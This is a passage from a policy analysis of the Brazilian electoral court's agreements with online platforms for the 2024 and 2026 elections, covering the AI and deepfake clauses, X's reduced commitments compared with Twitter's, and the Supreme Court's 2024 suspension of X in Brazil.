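The 2022 count covers nine months and includes the unrest after the vote, while the 2024 count covers less than five months and stops on the day of the run-off. These differences explain only part of the gap, since the daily average also fell, from about 158 alerts to 36. The type of election probably explains more. In a presidential race, the whole country has the same candidates and hears the same rumours, so thousands of people can report one false claim about the voting machines. In a municipal election, most rumours concern a single town, and many disputes go straight to a local judge.

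The court also redesigned the form for 2024 and accepted more kinds of complaint, which should have raised the number of alerts, all else being equal. X was offline for much of the campaign. Comparing 2026 with 2022 would be fairer because both were general elections, but only if the court counted alerts the same way in both years.

### The 2026 agreements

Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026) reported that the TSE's president, Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, met the seven companies on 16 July 2026. He signed the memoranda with Google, X, TikTok, Kwai, Telegram and LinkedIn on 23 July. The TSE (2026) announced the agreements as an expansion of its cooperation with platforms, which overstates the change, because much of the wording comes from 2024. O Dia's *TSE firma parcerias com plataformas digitais para as eleições de 2026* (2026) summed up the contents of the new memoranda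 as reporting channels, staff training and communication tools.

| Company | Clause on AI | Route for the court's reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | SIADE | None |
| X | Yes | X's own e-mail address | 24 hours to receive and process a report |
| TikTok | No | A channel that TikTok chooses | None |
| Kwai | No | SIADE | None |
| Telegram | No | SIADE | None |
| LinkedIn | No | SIADE | None |

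The court presented Meta's agreement, in the TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026), as one that provides reporting channels and direct communication with voters.

The AI clauses are about sharing knowledge. In the TSE's memorandum with Google (2026), both sides agree to exchange information, technical knowledge and good practice on preventing, detecting and mitigating disinformation and the deceptive use of digital technologies, "especially" AI systems, and to do so continuously, promptly and in good faith. For example, Google might brief the court on a new voice-cloning tool. The clause in the TSE's memorandum with X (2026) is shorter, covers only mitigation and doesn't mention continuity or speed. Neither company promises in these clauses to label or remove deepfakes, so the clauses don't directly help a candidate who is the victim of one.

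The agreements with Kwai and Telegram still cover AI indirectly, through the electoral rules. The TSE's memorandum with Kwai (2026) refers to those rules as amended in March 2026, so the court can report breaches of the new 72-hour ban on synthetic content about candidates. The TSE's memorandum with Telegram (2026) refers to the rules and their amendments in general, which also lets the court report these breaches.

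The companies no longer all use the same reporting route. Google, Kwai, Telegram and LinkedIn still receive reports through SIADE, but X now takes them by e-mail. The TSE's memorandum with TikTok (2026) commits the company only to naming a channel, and drops the 24-hour target and the reference to the court's repository of decisions. None of the six texts in the table mentions CIEDDE, so the companies no longer promise to cooperate with it, though this does not establish that the court closed the centre. If TikTok and X handle reports outside SIADE, the court will find it harder to keep a single record of what platforms did.

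Some smaller changes follow the same pattern. TikTok's election label now links to TikTok's own information page instead of the electoral courts' website. Kwai replaced its general training for court staff with a session on its in-house reporting tool, and its training for fact-checkers and researchers with a session for political parties. Kwai must treat the parties equally in that session and does not promise them extra reach. The TSE's memorandum with LinkedIn (2026) is close to the 2024 version, but it drops the CIEDDE clause and adds a right to withdraw.

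The legal terms became more uniform. All six agreements expire at the end of 2026, and either side can leave any of them at any time by written notice. Under X's 2024 agreement, only X had that right. Telegram and X kept their exemptions from liability.

The stronger demands again came from binding rules. Four days after signing the memoranda, the court issued *Portaria nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (TSE, 2026), an order on the compliance plans that platforms had to submit. Sacchitiello (2026) reported in *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições* that platforms with more than five million users in Brazil had to show how they would limit risks to the election. They had to submit their plans by 16 August, the day the official campaign began, according to InfoMoney's *Big techs apresentam medidas para combater fake news* (2026). Pontalti and colleagues had recommended something similar,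 with stricter duties for platforms above a certain number of users.

A case from the same week shows that the AI clauses have little bearing on an actual deepfake. On 25 July the Liberal Party's convention played an AI-generated video of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, endorsing his son Flávio for president. The video opened with a notice that it was a simulation. A lawyer quoted by Correio Braziliense saw signs of a possible breach of the deepfake ban. Under the court's literal reading of the ban, the notice would not be a defence, though it may matter that the convention took place before the official campaign. Either way, the outcome depends on the electoral rules rather than the memoranda.

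By early December 2026, neither the court nor the companies appeared to have published results for the 2026 agreements. It may be too soon to expect them, since Meta published its report on the 2024 election in December 2024 and the court's report on 2022 appeared in 2023.

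## Did X take part, and on what terms?

X formally took part. Its Brazilian company, X Brasil, was the last of the seven to sign, on 6 August 2024, and the court signed the next day. X promised much less than it had for the 2020 and 2022 elections, when it was called Twitter. Ten days after the court signed, X closed its Brazilian office, and a Supreme Court order blocked the platform in Brazil from 30 August to 8 October.

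### The terms

Under the TSE's memorandum with X, the company cooperates within its technical and commercial possibilities. This limit appears in the preamble and again in the clause on CIEDDE, under which the two sides were to draw up a joint work plan. The commercial limit excuses X from measures it could carry out but would rather not pay for, and the memorandum doesn't specify who decides when that limit applies.

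Community Notes is the only measure listed under reliable information. Volunteer contributors can attach a note with context to any post. A note becomes public only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. X does not see the text beforehand, and its staff cannot edit it.

If a post falsely claimed that voting in a town had moved to Monday, a contributor could write a note linking to the official calendar, and other users would see the note once contributors with differing views had approved it. This might work well for a simple error about a date. It would probably work less well for a rumour about the voting machines, on which contributors may split along political lines, or for a small-town story that few contributors see. The clause also commits X to nothing new, since X already offered this feature, and it gives the court no role in the process.

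X agreed to apply only its own rules to reports from the court. These include a Civic Integrity Policy, which bans using the platform to manipulate or interfere in elections. Under its rules, X could limit a post's visibility, label it, remove it or suspend the account. The proviso that such a measure does not in itself confirm an electoral offence is sensible, because moderators do not decide whether someone broke electoral law, and a candidate should not be able to present X's label as proof of a rival's guilt. X also declined to keep data on reported accounts longer than the law requires, unless it received a formal legal request.

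The preamble records that X does not allow paid promotion of political propaganda in Brazil, which explains why the agreement has no advertising clause.

### What Twitter had promised

The TSE's memorandum for the 2022 elections, *Memorando de Entendimento-TSE nº 23/2021*, dates from November 2021, about a year before Elon Musk bought Twitter. It is longer and far more specific than the 2024 memorandum.

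| Promise | Twitter, for 2022 | X, for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Search prompts leading to the TSE | Three kinds | Dropped |
| Curated collections of reliable posts | Yes | Dropped |
| Election emojis | Up to four | Dropped |
| Support for the TSE's live broadcasts | Yes | Dropped |
| Training for parties, fact-checkers and researchers | Yes | Dropped |
| Educational booklets | Yes | Dropped |
| Special channel for court orders | Yes | Dropped; training covers how to send orders |
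| Training for court staff | Yes | Kept, with judges added |
| Diligent review of the court's reports | Yes | Kept, in almost the same words |
| Channel for the court's reports | Yes | Kept, through SIADE |
| Community Notes | Not mentioned | Added |

The biggest loss was probably the search prompts, which the 2024 text does not provide for. In 2022, Twitter was to show a message from the court above the results when users searched for election terms. One prompt answered false claims about the voting machines, and Twitter was to switch it on at key points in the electoral calendar. Another, with practical information for voters, was to run continuously from 20 July to November. Twitter and the court could agree on extra prompts if a serious rumour broke out. The court supplied the message, link and search terms for each prompt, so it could reach people while they were looking for answers.

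X's change of ownership is the more likely reason it offered less in 2024, although neither side gave a reason. Lower national attention to municipal elections is a weaker explanation because the 2020 elections were also municipal. In the TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento-TSE nº 38/2020* (2020), Twitter promised a search prompt, emojis, support for live broadcasts, and street displays of the court's posts in selected state capitals. X brought back the prompts in its 2026 memorandum, on a best-efforts basis.

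### From a blocking order to a blocked platform

The Supreme Court (STF), not the TSE, suspended X. The two courts are easy to confuse because some justices sit on both. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who ordered the suspension, was president of the TSE until June 2024. His successor at the TSE, Cármen Lúcia, voted on the suspension as a Supreme Court justice.

The case began with a criminal investigation. According to an STF order that X published in English, the investigation arose from profiles that announced a project in March 2024 to expose federal police officers working on cases before the court. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that accounts then harassed an officer who had worked on investigations led by Moraes and published photographs of the officer's family, including a child. One account reposted a picture of the officer under the word "Wanted".

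According to the suspension order (Moraes, 2024), Moraes ordered X on 7 August, the day Cármen Lúcia signed the memorandum, to block the accounts of nine people within two hours or pay R$50,000 a day. X received the blocking order on 12 August and did not comply. When a court official tried to serve notice of the fine, the lawyer named as X's legal representative had already left the post. The successor, Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição, who had signed the memorandum for X a few days earlier, did not answer the official's e-mail.

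On 16 August, the first day of official campaigning, Moraes gave X another 24 hours and threatened Villa Nova Conceição with a daily fine and arrest. The next day, X announced that it was ending its operations in Brazil but would keep the service available there. It closed its office, dismissed its staff and withdrew its representative, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024).

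Moraes next made Musk's satellite internet company, Starlink, jointly liable for X's fines. He then gave Musk and X 24 hours to name a new representative or face suspension. They let the deadline pass, and on 30 August he ordered the telecommunications regulator to block the platform nationwide. A Supreme Court panel unanimously upheld the decision on 2 September (Azedo, 2024, *Turma do Supremo endossa medidas contra Musk*).

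### Free speech and obedience to the courts

X presented the dispute as one about censorship. In its statement of 17 August, which Moraes quoted in full, X objected that the order was secret, that the Brazilian public did not know about it and that the Supreme Court had not heard X's many appeals. It also objected that Moraes had threatened to arrest an employee even though the Brazilian staff did not control what the platform blocked. Moraes had ordered X to block whole accounts, which blocks lawful posts along with unlawful ones.

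Moraes relied mainly on two duties. Any company operating in Brazil must obey Brazilian court orders and challenge them by appeal, and a foreign company must have a representative in the country who can receive lawsuits. Moraes argued that X was trying to put itself beyond the reach of the law by closing its office to escape the orders. He cited Brazil's 2014 internet law as the basis for suspension and pointed out that fines had failed. Google and Meta had carried out his blocking orders on time.

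Human Rights Watch wrote that for three weeks X neither obeyed the decisions nor appealed against them. But Moraes himself quoted a ruling of 16 August, in what he called an identical situation, in which the panel refused to consider X's appeal because it held that X had no standing to contest the blocking of its users' accounts. The panel would probably have refused to consider an appeal in this case too. X's complaint that nobody would hear it therefore has some substance, but it does not explain why X should have been free to operate without a representative.

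Cármen Lúcia (2024) presented the court's side as a matter of sovereignty. In her vote, she asked whether a foreign company could work in Brazil in a "bubble" outside the law, and answered that X was not banned but had to comply like everyone else. She did not mention the October elections or the memorandum she had signed less than four weeks earlier.

Moraes mentioned the elections as part of his case for acting urgently. He argued that X's withdrawal from Brazilian jurisdiction just before the vote could expose voters to mass disinformation, and he warned that extremists might use AI to steer them covertly. This was a prediction about what X would allow. He did not cite the memorandum, and his conditions for lifting the block were unrelated to it. X had to obey the orders in the case, pay its fines and name a representative.

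It is less clear whether a nationwide block was proportionate. X had more than 21 million active users in Brazil by its own count, according to Semafor's *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk’s X following disinformation fight* (2024), and nearly all of them had no connection to the nine accounts. Human Rights Watch, which criticized X's conduct, still found that the block harmed users' freedom of expression, access to information and participation in public life. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights said in a joint declaration that blocking an entire platform is an extreme measure that must meet strict legal requirements, according to the Inter-American Law Review.

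Moraes also set a fine of R$50,000 a day for any person or company that used technical tricks, such as a virtual private network (VPN), to get around the block. He had first set the same daily rate for X itself, and it is hard to defend for an individual user. Cármen Lúcia stressed that the fine applied only to using such tools to reach X, not to using VPNs in general. Brazil's bar association challenged the fine in the case described in the STF's *ADPF 1190* (2024).

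The Novo party challenged the whole decision, alleging that Moraes wanted to contain the narratives of political groups opposed to him, with a direct impact on the results of the municipal elections, according to the STF (2024). The sequence of events fits this charge poorly, though the timing makes it superficially plausible. X could have avoided the block at several points, and the deadlines followed its own refusals.

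### The return of X

On 21 September, X complied with the orders to suspend the accounts and name a representative, again Villa Nova Conceição, Brasil de Fato reported. Moraes then set further conditions, according to Correio Braziliense (2024). Starlink had to say whether it would drop its appeals and let the court use its frozen money for the fines, and Villa Nova Conceição had to pay R$300,000. X owed another R$10 million because users had regained access for two days during the suspension, A Gazeta do Acre reported.

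The last delay came when X mistakenly sent about R$28 million (US$5.2 million) to the wrong bank account. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) cites a report of the error from 4 October, two days before the vote. The court confirmed the payment on 7 October, and Moraes lifted the ban the next day (Sahmkow, *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk’s X after platform complies*, AFP, 2024). X might just have been back in time for voting day if it had sent the money to the right account.

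### What was left of the agreement

Official campaigning began on 16 August and the first round of voting was on 6 October, a period of 52 days including voting day. X was available for the first 14 days and suspended for the other 38, apart from the brief return in September. It was available again for the last 19 days before the run-off on 27 October, which only some of the larger cities held.

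The agreement could not work as written for the full 14 days, because X Brasil, which had promised training sessions, regular meetings and a contact person, had no office or staff in the country from the second day of the campaign. X may have handled reports from abroad, since the reporting channel needed only an e-mail address and a login.

X's exit clause let it withdraw if changes by the TSE or "other government bodies" substantially affected the cooperation. The block may have met that test, if the Supreme Court counts as such a body, but X does not seem to have used the clause. The TSE's results report treats X as a partner throughout and states only that the suspension limited what the company did under the memorandum. It credits X with four things:

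- It supplied an e-mail address so that the court could create its access to SIADE.
- It took part in reviewing the court's reports of possible breaches of X's rules.
- It joined a round table with other technology companies for staff of the TSE and representatives of the regional courts.
- It created an election page that summarised X's relevant rules and policies.

The court did not date any of these, so it is impossible to tell which came before the block. The memorandum had not required an election page, but X's page explained X's own rules and was not a substitute for the old prompts that sent voters to the court.

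The round table is the only training activity the TSE lists for X. Meta held eight meetings at regional courts, and TikTok visited seven regional courts. The court's judicial school also made an online module on the platforms' policies and measures against disinformation, with material from the six other companies but none from X. The suspension could explain why X's material is missing, as could the loss of the Brazilian staff who would have written it.
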